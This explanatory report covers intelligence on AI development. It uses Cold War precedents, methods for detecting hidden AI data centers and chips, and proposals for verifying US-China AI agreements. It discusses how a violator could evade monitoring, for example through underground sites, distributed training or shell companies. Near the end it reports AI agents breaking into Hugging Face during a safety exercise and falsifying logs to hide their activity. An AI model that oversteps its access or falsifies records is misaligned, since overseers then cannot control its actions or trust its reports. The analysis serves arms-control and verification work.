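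Intelligence agencies failed mainly because a weapons institute could look very much like a vaccine institute. Both use the same fermenters and freeze-dryers, so photographs of the buildings helped little. Soviet managers also told many of their own staff a cover story. The agencies needed a source senior enough to know what the work was for, and none came to them for about 15 years.

### Soviet computing and cybernetics

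Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Soviet scientists stretched the term to cover almost any use of computers, and in 1961 the Communist Party added cybernetics to its program. Enthusiasts proposed a national network of computer centers to plan the whole economy. Officials in Washington had to judge whether this would give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage.

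The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, according to the historian of Soviet science Gerovitch (2008). Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how alarm about the field spread. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led the CIA's work on cybernetics, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials at the defense secretary's house, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, wrote that by 1970 the Soviets might run whole industries with "self-teaching computers". He concluded that "we are finished" if America went on neglecting cybernetics.

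The CIA's reports then became more specific. In 1964 its analysts wrote that Soviet planners had chosen a site in Moscow for the center of an automated economic information system. In 1965 they expected regional computer centers to be linked by 1967, and in 1966 they counted 350 centers that might join the network.

In reality, the Soviet Union had very few computers. The Moscow institute responsible for designing the planning system had no building of its own until the mid-1970s. It received its first computer in 1967, a slow and unreliable machine that it installed in a local high school. Its first network had only two computers. In 1968, all of Lithuania had nine computers. Soviet officials also resisted the system because a computer that made economic decisions would have taken power from them.

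The CIA (1964) also examined Soviet AI research, including pattern recognition, machine learning and models of the brain. Its analysts relied mainly on open Soviet publications. They judged the work "about as advanced" as America's and expected it to progress at least as fast. They thought significant theoretical achievements were highly probable within five years, and that Soviet engineers would probably "be able to produce the equipment" when it was needed.

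The forecast about theory was good. In 1968 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in Moscow published results on when a machine can learn reliably from examples, and researchers still use them. The forecast about equipment was badly wrong. Published papers were decent evidence of Soviet mathematicians' skill, but not of whether Soviet factories would make enough computers. The analysts had also treated lively public debate among scientists as a sign of official commitment. Baltic Worlds blames the wider scare on much the same confusion between scientists' enthusiasm and government policy.

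The scare did little lasting damage. Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare American and Soviet work, and Wiesner set up a panel of experts. It met several times in 1963 and disbanded after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. Wiesner thought a "cybernetics gap" was "ridiculous in the extreme". Ford had spoken to Schlesinger as a private citizen, and the CIA took no official position, so one analyst's warning reached the White House without the debate among agencies that an estimate usually goes through. In the missile gap estimates, that debate had put the Army's objection on record, though it had not prevented the error.

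Analysts of Chinese AI are less likely to repeat this mistake, because they count chips as well as reading plans. The greater risk now is that they rely on those counts and neglect the research papers, as many people did with DeepSeek.

### How well the precedents fit AI

A lack of evidence can mean opposite things, as it did in the missile and biological cases. Analysts found no missile sites because there were hardly any, but they found few biological weapons institutes because those looked like ordinary institutes. The meaning depends on how much a program of a given size would have to leave visible. A training campus drawing hundreds of megawatts is closer to the missile case. Analysts recognized Soviet launch complexes by their resemblance to the test range, and Epoch AI's staff have recognized data centers in a similar way. A project spread over small sites, which a government might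 try to hide, would be closer to Biopreparat.

Counting launchers came much closer to measuring the threat than counting data centers does, because a data center, unlike a single-purpose launch pad, has many uses.

The Soviet use of civilian cover is only partly comparable to AI development. Biopreparat's false civilian identity hid work that a treaty prohibited, so proof of that work would have settled whether the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty. Most Chinese AI companies really are civilian, and no treaty forbids what they do. The same model can answer customers' questions and help a military planner. An agency could therefore learn everything about such a company's work and still disagree with its allies about whether the work was a threat.

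The Cold War precedents apply most closely to AI in showing the value of human sources. Penkovsky and Pasechnik knew about decisions and purposes that photographs could not show, and a senior researcher at a Chinese laboratory might know as much about its plans. But such sources are rare, and agencies cannot plan when someone will defect. Knowing only where people work is less useful. The letters from the German scientists showed where they worked but not how much progress they had made, and the author list of an AI paper doesn't show progress either.

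AI development moves much faster than any of the four Soviet programs did. Thirteen months passed between Corona's first usable film and the estimate that ended belief in the missile gap, which is longer than the lag most outside testers have measured for Chinese models. Evidence can also arrive faster, because analysts can test a model within days of its release, which they could not do with Soviet missiles.

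AI has no equivalent of the 1949 Soviet atomic test. A bomb exploded in the open air scatters debris even if its makers want to keep it secret, and Stalin did not realize that the United States was looking for that debris. A laboratory can test a new AI model in private without leaving any such trace. Its power use might reveal that it was training a model, but not how good the model was. An atomic test also shows that a state has built a working bomb, whereas AI capability grows by degrees, so analysts cannot predict the date of a single event and then be proved right or wrong by it.

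Some historians doubt the wider comparison between China and the Soviet Union. Melvyn Leffler warned in 2019 that confusing the two is dangerous, and Odd Arne Westad pointed out the same year how closely China's economy is tied to America's. Neither was writing about intelligence on AI, but the economic difference affects how it can be collected. American companies did not sell missile engines to the Soviet Union under Khrushchev. Chinese laboratories depend heavily on foreign chips, so investigators can ask Nvidia for its sales records. This dependence also makes it harder to infer the laboratories' progress from what China builds at home.

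In Steury's account, the analysts of 1949 went wrong partly because they judged a new program by the timetable of the one they knew best. Someone who expects Chinese AI to follow the pattern of Soviet missiles would make a similar mistake.

These four cases are also a skewed sample, because historians write more about famous failures than about years of competent counting. According to the CIA's review of the missile gap, American intelligence kept an accurate, up-to-date picture of Soviet ICBM launchers after 1961. The agency was assessing itself, but the accuracy of the September 1961 forecast supports the claim, at least for the short term. Analysts succeeded because satellites could photograph launchers in the open. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be reliable figures on chips and who uses them, which analysts of China still lack.

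## Finding a secret AI project

No public evidence shows that any state is running a large secret AI project. This is reassuring only if outsiders would probably have noticed one, and public research suggests that their chances of noticing depend heavily on the project's size.

### What a state might hide

A state could hide any of four things:

- The site. A building full of AI chips draws power and gives off heat, and somebody had to supply the chips. Analysts can look for it with satellites, electricity records and sales data.
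- The purpose of a known site. A data center looks much the same from outside whether its chips serve customers or train a model for the army. Analysts need documents or people who know what the work is for, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons institutes.
- The users of a known site. Contracts and payments are better evidence than pictures, which do not show whose work the chips are doing.
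- The capability of a model that never leaves the laboratory. Analysts need the model itself, its test results or someone who has used it.

China has the same difficulty with unreleased American models. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Anthropic's Mythos was not available for anyone to try, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. This may be slightly overstated, since China could also learn part of what a model can do from published test results and from people with access to it.

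A data center's purpose is especially hard to judge in China because companies there have so many links to the armed forces. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) identified 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers and found that at least 88 had ties to the military, the defense industry or sanctioned bodies. Strider sells this kind of research, but even if its count is right, such ties are too common to be good evidence of a secret project.

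### How small a site analysts could find

*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how small a site can be before each detection method stops working. Its ratings for three methods are below.

| Method | Concealed? | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
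| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Electricity records | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A state can use satellites without anyone's permission, but a rival can close its airspace to the state's aircraft and refuse to let its utilities share electricity records.

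Smaller sites are harder to identify in satellite images because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers to remove 10 megawatts of heat. The array would look out of place on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100 H100e, the whole site fits into a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

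Smaller sites are also harder to identify by their electricity use. Roughly 1,300 to 30,000 known data centers worldwide draw at least one megawatt, the load of a site with 1,000 H100e, and so do large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. A site with 100 H100e draws about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of ordinary businesses.

Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate how large a project must be for two other methods to detect it. Intercepting network traffic is of limited use because chips training a model exchange most of their data inside the building. Vibration sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be close to it, so they are not suitable for searching a whole country.

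The evidence for the 10,000 H100e threshold is thin and comes largely from one open-source program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The paper does not report how often it mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters a great deal when scanning a whole country. Epoch AI's staff, who do this work by hand, warn that they can miss sites of up to 100 megawatts. A data center may therefore start to look distinctive at 10 megawatts but need to be larger before anyone would find it.

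The ratings for concealed sites are even less certain, and Koopmanschap and Barten call this area under-investigated. They conclude that a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public methods can.

A site that a state might be able to hide could train a strong model by 2026 standards. At 30% of peak speed, 10,000 H100e could repeat DeepSeek V4-Pro's main training run in 19 days. The same run would take 1,000 H100e about six months and 100 H100e more than five years. A run as large as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 would take 10,000 H100e more than four months. Experiments and post-training would require more time or more chips.

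### The chips nobody has traced

Analysts can also limit the possible size of a secret project by subtracting the chips they can account for from all the chips in the world. *How to Catch a GPU* takes its figures from Epoch AI:

- Frontier AI chips worldwide: 20.2 million
- Traced to the company that owns them: 15.7 million
- Not traced to a company: 4.5 million, of which about 1.1 million are in China's total and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners

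The paper argues that analysts could probably trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. It treats this as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. Its total is close to ChinaTalk's worldwide figure of 20 million H100 equivalents, so the paper is probably using the same unit.

The paper does not calculate how many more chips analysts could trace, so the reduction from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment. It is least reliable for China, where American agencies most need it, because the 1.1 million chips attributed to China but to no particular company would exceed the limit by themselves.

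The recorded owner of a traced chip may no longer have it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of these chips may be among the 15.7 million, recorded under a company that bought them and passed them on. If so, analysts who subtract all 15.7 million are subtracting some chips whose location they don't know.

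A government could also take over part of a well-known company's data center for secret work, which would not change the count of known chips. A comment under Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable* (2026) argues that if an agreement banned new training but let companies run existing models, legitimate work would keep their chips busy and make forbidden work harder for monitors to spot.

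In another respect the limit is too generous, because a million chips in one place would be very hard to miss. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, the AI data center with the most compute, at 1.1 million H100e and 946 megawatts. A million H100e of Huawei chips would draw about 2,100 megawatts, at the ratio measured at Horinger. The largest site a state could realistically hide is probably much smaller than one holding all the missing chips. The count is more useful for judging how much compute a state could spread across many hidden sites.

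The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made its own estimate of how much of the world's AI compute China could obtain by diverting chips without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate is for Plan A, the group's proposed agreement between the United States and China, and assumes that China began a competent effort one year before the agreement. The group's 80% range, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1% to 1.4%, which would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips.

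This is far below a million, but the estimate assumes that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies, many of which do not exist yet, so it is a poor guide to what could be hidden now. The group's own median is 1.5 million H100e, because its scenario has many more chips in the world by the time of the agreement. Its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the plan and say they are still very uncertain.

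### How to combine weak evidence

Most signs of a secret project also have innocent explanations. Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change an analyst's mind:

- New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the project exists ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. An analyst starts with a 2% probability that a rival has a secret project, or odds of 1 to 49. Two pieces of evidence then arrive:

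- Satellite images show a guarded building with heavy cooling that no public plan explains. The analyst would expect to see this 60% of the time if the project exists and 10% of the time if it does not, so the odds rise sixfold.
- Several leading researchers stop publishing at about the same time. The chances are 50% and 10%, so the odds rise fivefold.

The odds are now 30 to 49, a probability of 38%. That would justify a serious effort to learn more, but not a public accusation.

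The calculation multiplies the two ratios, which is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. But a secret center for simulating weapons would explain both the building and the missing researchers. Once the analyst allows for this, the second piece of evidence might raise the odds by only half, and the probability would be 16%. It could be lower still because researchers also go quiet for commercial reasons.

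Suppose the analyst returns to 38% and orders a search, which finds nothing. The odds should then fall in proportion to the chance that the search would have missed a real project. If the search never raises a false alarm, the results are:

| Chance that the search would have found a real project | Probability of a project after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 10% | 36% |

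A failed search is strong evidence of absence only in the first row. A thorough satellite survey might provide nearly as strong evidence about an unconcealed site of 100,000 H100e, but it would provide almost none about a site of 1,000. A search that covers too little ground is also inconclusive, as the U-2 flights of the missile gap years were.

False alarms matter just as much when there are many places to look. Strider cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. If one of 250 housed a secret project, a test that caught 90% of real projects and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary sites would flag about 26 sites. Each flagged site would have less than a 4% chance of being the right one. An agency could use such a test to decide where to look next, but the result would be weak grounds for confronting another government.

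### The speculation about Beijing's military complex

On 30 January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex southwest of Beijing. It covers about 1,500 acres, and intelligence officers believe it could be a bunker for military leaders in a nuclear war, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*.

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggested that the complex might also hide a secret AGI program. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, but was giving his personal opinion. He argued that the complex has enough space for an enormous data center and that its official purpose would explain the heavy security. The Financial Times had reported signs of underground construction, and a nearby lake could provide cooling. He also argued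 that a single large campus trains models more efficiently than several distant ones.

Most of these features would be expected in a wartime command center, which would need security and underground space whether or not it held any AI chips. If an analyst thought such features were 90% likely for a secret AI campus and 80% likely for an ordinary command center (again, illustrative figures), a prior probability of 2% would rise to only 2.2%. A simpler explanation is that the complex will replace the army's existing command center in the Western Hills, as military experts expect, according to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*.

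Webster's argument for a single campus is somewhat persuasive, but it applies to any large site in China. A single campus would also be harder to keep secret, because one with Huawei chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s would draw about 210 megawatts.

Webster reported finding no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex, based on a preliminary review that he called non-specialist. He added that the Chinese government would hide such evidence if it had a secret program. That is true, so his search had little chance of succeeding even if the program existed. Finding nothing should therefore leave the theory almost as likely as before, and cannot make it more likely.

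No one seems to have published a detailed rebuttal, perhaps because Webster presented the idea as speculation. The theory would deserve more attention if analysts saw power lines or cooling equipment far beyond a headquarters' needs, traced a large delivery of AI chips to the complex, or learned that AI researchers had moved there. Finding some servers there would not be enough, since any modern command center needs them.

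### Smaller and more scattered projects

The compute needed for a given level of ability falls over time, while the size at which a site becomes visible stays roughly the same. If better algorithms halved that compute every year, a model that needs 100,000 H100e today would need 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. A project that satellites could find now would then fit in an ordinary-looking building.

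Better chips have a similar effect. As Chinese chips improve, the same computing capacity will need less power and less visible cooling.

However, a secret project that stays small would fall behind. With the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, it could train a model in three years that matches today's models, but open laboratories would have advanced further by then. A small project poses more danger of developing a specific ability, such as designing a biological weapon, than of overtaking everyone else. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, relays the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret military project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation assumes a working agreement that restricts progress elsewhere, which would leave the secret project with fewer advances to copy.

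A developer could avoid needing a large building by dividing the training among many small sites that exchange results over ordinary networks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, found that this was a gap in its own proposed agreement. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews published experiments and uses a purpose-built simulator to predict how well such training would work on a larger scale than anyone has tried. MIRI then tightened its definition of the clusters that owners would have to register. It calculates that the change would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites.

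MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and a single site could lead inspectors to others. Dispersal makes each site harder to spot but involves far more people and connections. MIRI's confidence also depends partly on the chip tracking, whistleblower protections and inspections that its proposed agreement would create. Without these, an intelligence agency today would have to rely on its own sources.

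### Insiders and network access

The chance of a leak should grow with the number of people who know the secret. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 100 such people would have a 10% chance of a leak that year. With 1,000 people the chance would be 63%.

The Soviet biological weapons program shows why such a model is too optimistic, since it had a huge staff but went about 15 years without a senior defector. A secret AI project could also give its staff a cover story, although the engineers training an AI model would be harder to mislead about its capabilities. An intelligence agency would learn more from one of these engineers than from a hundred electricians, who might know only that a building needed a lot of power.

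*Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in March 2026 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important as it makes technical collection cheap and floods analysts with noise and false information. It also warns that security services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources. Recruiting an engineer from a secret laboratory could therefore become more valuable and more difficult.

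Access to a project's network could reveal the size of a model from training logs and how good it was from internal test results, neither of which satellites or chip counts can show. The largest state hacking organizations have over 1,000 people, including spies and programmers, and can run operations that last for years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen*. The article is about protecting American laboratories, but a secret Chinese project would have to withstand similar efforts by the United States.

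Some evidence suggests that intruders can get into AI data centers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on a leading American technology company's data center in which someone stole intellectual property. The researchers behind the report say they learned of the attack while speaking to officials and data center operators, and the article does not name the company. A secret project would probably have stricter security than a commercial data center and might have no outside connection, in which case an agency would again need someone inside.

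## Intelligence in the verification of AI agreements

An agreement to limit AI would give intelligence agencies a more specific task. Today an American analyst who finds an unexplained data center in China has to work out what it is for. If both countries had promised to declare every large data center, an undeclared one would be a violation whatever its purpose, and the analyst would only have to show that it held AI chips. No such agreement exists. Researchers have proposed ways to verify one, or check that each side is keeping it, and their proposals borrow heavily from nuclear arms control.

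### The division of labor in nuclear treaties

Under nuclear treaties, governments used their own satellites to check what was visible from above and needed the other side's cooperation for the rest. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. Each side therefore declared its numbers twice a year and allowed up to 18 visits a year by the other's inspectors, who chose which missiles to examine. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026, but the satellites kept working throughout.

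Aaron Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to use national technical means and forbade the other to interfere with them. SALT I also banned deliberate concealment, but let both sides keep their existing construction practices. Under an AI agreement with the same wording, China could not roof over its cooling towers to hide them from satellites, but Chinese builders who already put substations indoors could continue to do so. Negotiators would need more specific wording, such as a requirement that operators leave cooling equipment in view.

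A rule like the one in SALT I would not protect spies. SALT I did not define national technical means, but governments understood the term to cover satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Akash Wasil and three colleagues use it more broadly in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, for anything a state can do without another state's approval, including rewarding whistleblowers and obtaining electricity data through espionage. Under the SALT I meaning, the treaty would protect the remote sensors that find buildings, but a government could still arrest an informant who knows what happens inside them.

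### Three proposals and how ready their methods are

Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for verifying AI agreements. A state could use five of them on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more involve inspecting data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on chips that report their location or any forbidden use.

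They also suggest how a violator might evade each of the five unilateral methods. It could put a data center underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, build inside a power plant to hide its electricity use, or pay through shell companies. It could keep the project small and secret to avoid whistleblowers. It could make its own chips, so little would appear in customs records. China is already making its own chips for other reasons, so customs data will become less useful even if nobody cheats.

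Wasil and colleagues hope that one verification method will detect what another misses. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. For example, an underground site beside a coastal power plant could evade both satellites and energy monitoring.

Two proposals from MIRI discuss how ready the methods are. The first is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart. The second, Scher's 2026 paper on research restrictions, informally ranks 28 mechanisms by their costs and benefits.

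| Measure | Readiness | Judgment by |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering | Straightforward to start | Scher |
| Compliance statements signed by several employees | Straightforward, but ineffective against a very competent violator | Scher |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Immediate, once a state grants access | Scher and Thiergart |
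| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology, plus access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-resistant processors that watch AI chips | One version in under two years, then fitted to existing chips | Scher and Thiergart |
| A data center that both sides trust to re-run each other's work | "A tall order" | Scher and Thiergart |

These are researchers' estimates, and nobody has tested the measures as a complete system against a state determined to cheat. The methods available today are mostly old and depend on people disclosing information or granting access. Scher and Thiergart still thought that states could probably verify many AI agreements, even soon, given strong political will and some participation by the monitored countries. Scher was less confident about verifying research bans.

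### A cap on training compute

Suppose states agreed to cap each training run at 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek V4-Pro's main run. Intelligence agencies could search on their own for large undeclared sites, although they would probably miss small ones. They could also look for chips missing from trade records. But they could not tell from outside whether a known data center had stayed under the cap.

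Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, because only a few factories make advanced chips and many scattered sites may be able to train a model together. Inspectors would count the chips once, and cameras or location checks would then show whether they stayed where they were.

Next, each operator would keep a register of what its chips had done, and verifiers would re-run a sample of the jobs. The aim is to show that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden run:

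- Share of chip time to explain = 1 − (cap ÷ operations the site could perform in a year)

At 30% of peak speed, 10,000 H100e could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations a year, so the operator would have to account for about 95% of the chips' time. The operator of a site with 100,000 H100e would have to account for 99.5%, and that of Colossus 2, with 1.1 million, for about 99.95%. Compliance is therefore hardest to verify at the biggest data centers, even though they are the easiest to find. A cap ten times higher would allow ten times as much unexplained time.

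Limiting the data flow between chips could avoid much of this bookkeeping. When chips train a model with 100 billion parameters, one full exchange of results between them could involve 200 gigabytes, while a 1,000-token answer to a user is about 4 kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Better methods of distributed training would make this limit less effective by reducing the data that chips must exchange.

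A state cannot yet verify what a rival's chips computed without either trusting the rival or seeing material the rival wants to keep secret. Re-running jobs requires a shared data center, which neither side has. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise training from monitors who see only power use. Kimpson and colleagues got more encouraging results in simulation, but nobody has repeated them at a real site whose owner was trying to cheat.

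A cap on pre-training would also cover a shrinking share of training, now that laboratories spend so much compute on reinforcement learning. Including reinforcement learning would make the cap harder to verify, because much of that stage consists of the model generating answers, which looks similar to serving users.

### A ban on certain research

A compute cap would not stop researchers from finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so some proposals would ban that research too. Satellites are nearly useless for detecting it. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that about half of them had required less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations, to develop. A single server could perform that many operations in under three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this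 size.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a violator would eventually want a bigger cluster to test them. Inspectors could review training on the large declared clusters for undisclosed methods. They might catch the violator using a forbidden discovery even if they had missed the research behind it. This would not help if the violator also had a large secret cluster.

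Intelligence agencies would do better to track people. Scher's best guess is that tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, but his estimates range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whether every software engineer counts. He thinks criminalizing the research might cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

He ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A state that runs a secret laboratory won't pay a fine, so someone else would have to fund the reward. Informants might also value asylum for their families more than money.

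If given access, inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared work does not explain. But a suspicious score would only justify further investigation, because researchers cannot reliably predict how good a model should be from what went into it. They also cannot prove that a model is incapable of doing the banned research itself.

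That last gap could undermine the whole approach. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any researchers, and the agencies will lose their most likely sources.

### A duty to report incidents

The third possible agreement would oblige states to tell each other about serious AI accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. The affected country could see this in its own network records, but it might not know whose model was responsible or whether the break-in was accidental or deliberate.

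An accident that stays inside a foreign laboratory may leave no sign outside, so a rival might learn of it only from an informant, an intercept or the laboratory's own report. Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Checking those reports would require access to the companies' records.

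Even the records may be false. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the same article. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. A company cannot report an accident it has not discovered, and no current method can prove that a state has reported every accident it knows about.

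Incomplete incident reporting would be less damaging than a hidden violation of a compute cap. An alert about an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital network is useful even if the sender withheld alerts about three others, but a compute cap loses much of its value if one large violator goes undetected.

### Detecting a violation in time

Wasil and colleagues say that verification should ideally give "early and reliable warning signs", meaning that it should be very likely to detect a violation before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Arms controllers have long used a similar standard. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if America could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit.

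The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, bases its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn material into a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, of plutonium still in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. An AI agreement would need similar deadlines:

- Time to notice + time to confirm + time to respond < time the violator needs

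The time available varies enormously with the type of violation.

| Violation | Time the violator needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 H100e already installed | 20 days | 30% of peak speed |
| A large new data center | About 20 months before training can start | Huawei's first building at Horinger, from land clearing to operation |
| A decisive advantage from a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute | More than ten years | AI Futures Project, assuming the agreement restrains everyone else |

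Satellites could give useful warning of a new data center even if analysts took months to interpret the images. They would be too slow for chips that are already running, which would need continuous monitoring inside the building. An agreement should therefore rely on intelligence mainly to find new or undeclared sites, and on cameras and devices to monitor declared ones.

Confirming a suspicion may take longer than forming it. The Megaspeed investigation, for example, had led to no charges after about two years. A government does not need courtroom proof to act against a treaty violator, but it must persuade its allies. If that took six months, the 20-day run would have finished long before.

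How much confidence is enough depends on what a violator could gain. If timely detection takes away the gain and brings a penalty, a calculating government is deterred when:

- Penalty ÷ gain > (1 − chance of detection) ÷ chance of detection

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty only has to exceed the gain to deter a violation, but with a 10% chance it has to be more than nine times the gain. This reasoning fails if one successful violation would make the violator too powerful to punish, whether by sanctions or sabotage. A government that fears this from advanced AI will want a very high chance of early detection, while one that expects gradual progress could accept a much lower one. The two could disagree about a treaty even if they agreed on every technical fact about verification.

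### What an accusation costs

An agency that finds a violation has to decide how much of its evidence to show. Samples that IAEA inspectors took at Yongbyon, North Korea, in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden waste sites. The United States let the IAEA show the photographs to its governing board in February 1993, and they persuaded the board to demand access to the sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

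States now lose fairly little by revealing satellite pictures, since anyone can buy good commercial ones. They lose more by revealing an intercept, for the same reason that prosecutors find it hard to use one in court. A description of a secret meeting may identify the only person who could have supplied it, and that person could then go to prison or worse. For AI, the evidence that is safest to publish shows buildings, while evidence about what a laboratory is training would probably come from human sources and computer networks.

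An accuser could wait for a second source that it is willing to reveal, but the violator would keep working in the meantime. It could also raise the matter privately, but the violator would still learn that somebody had noticed. An inspection is a better option if the accuser can request one without explaining everything it knows, or can include the suspected site in a list of ordinary sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any facility, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. One reason may be that an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, as the United States was embarrassed after 2003 by its claims about Iraqi weapons. AI companies would also object because a rival could invent suspicions to see their methods.

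### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have taken only the first steps toward any of this. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

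The announcement did not explain how the channel would work. On 28 September, the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the channel had no start date, and that neither the incidents that would trigger it nor the information to be shared had been defined. By 17 November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

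Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. His remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), did not list verification as a topic.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not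 mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Intelligence could do little to check a promise that officers will consider a machine's recommendations before acting on them. A satellite cannot show whether an officer considered a recommendation or just pressed a button. In 1994 the United States and Russia promised to stop aiming missiles at each other, and that promise was also hard to verify and easy to reverse.

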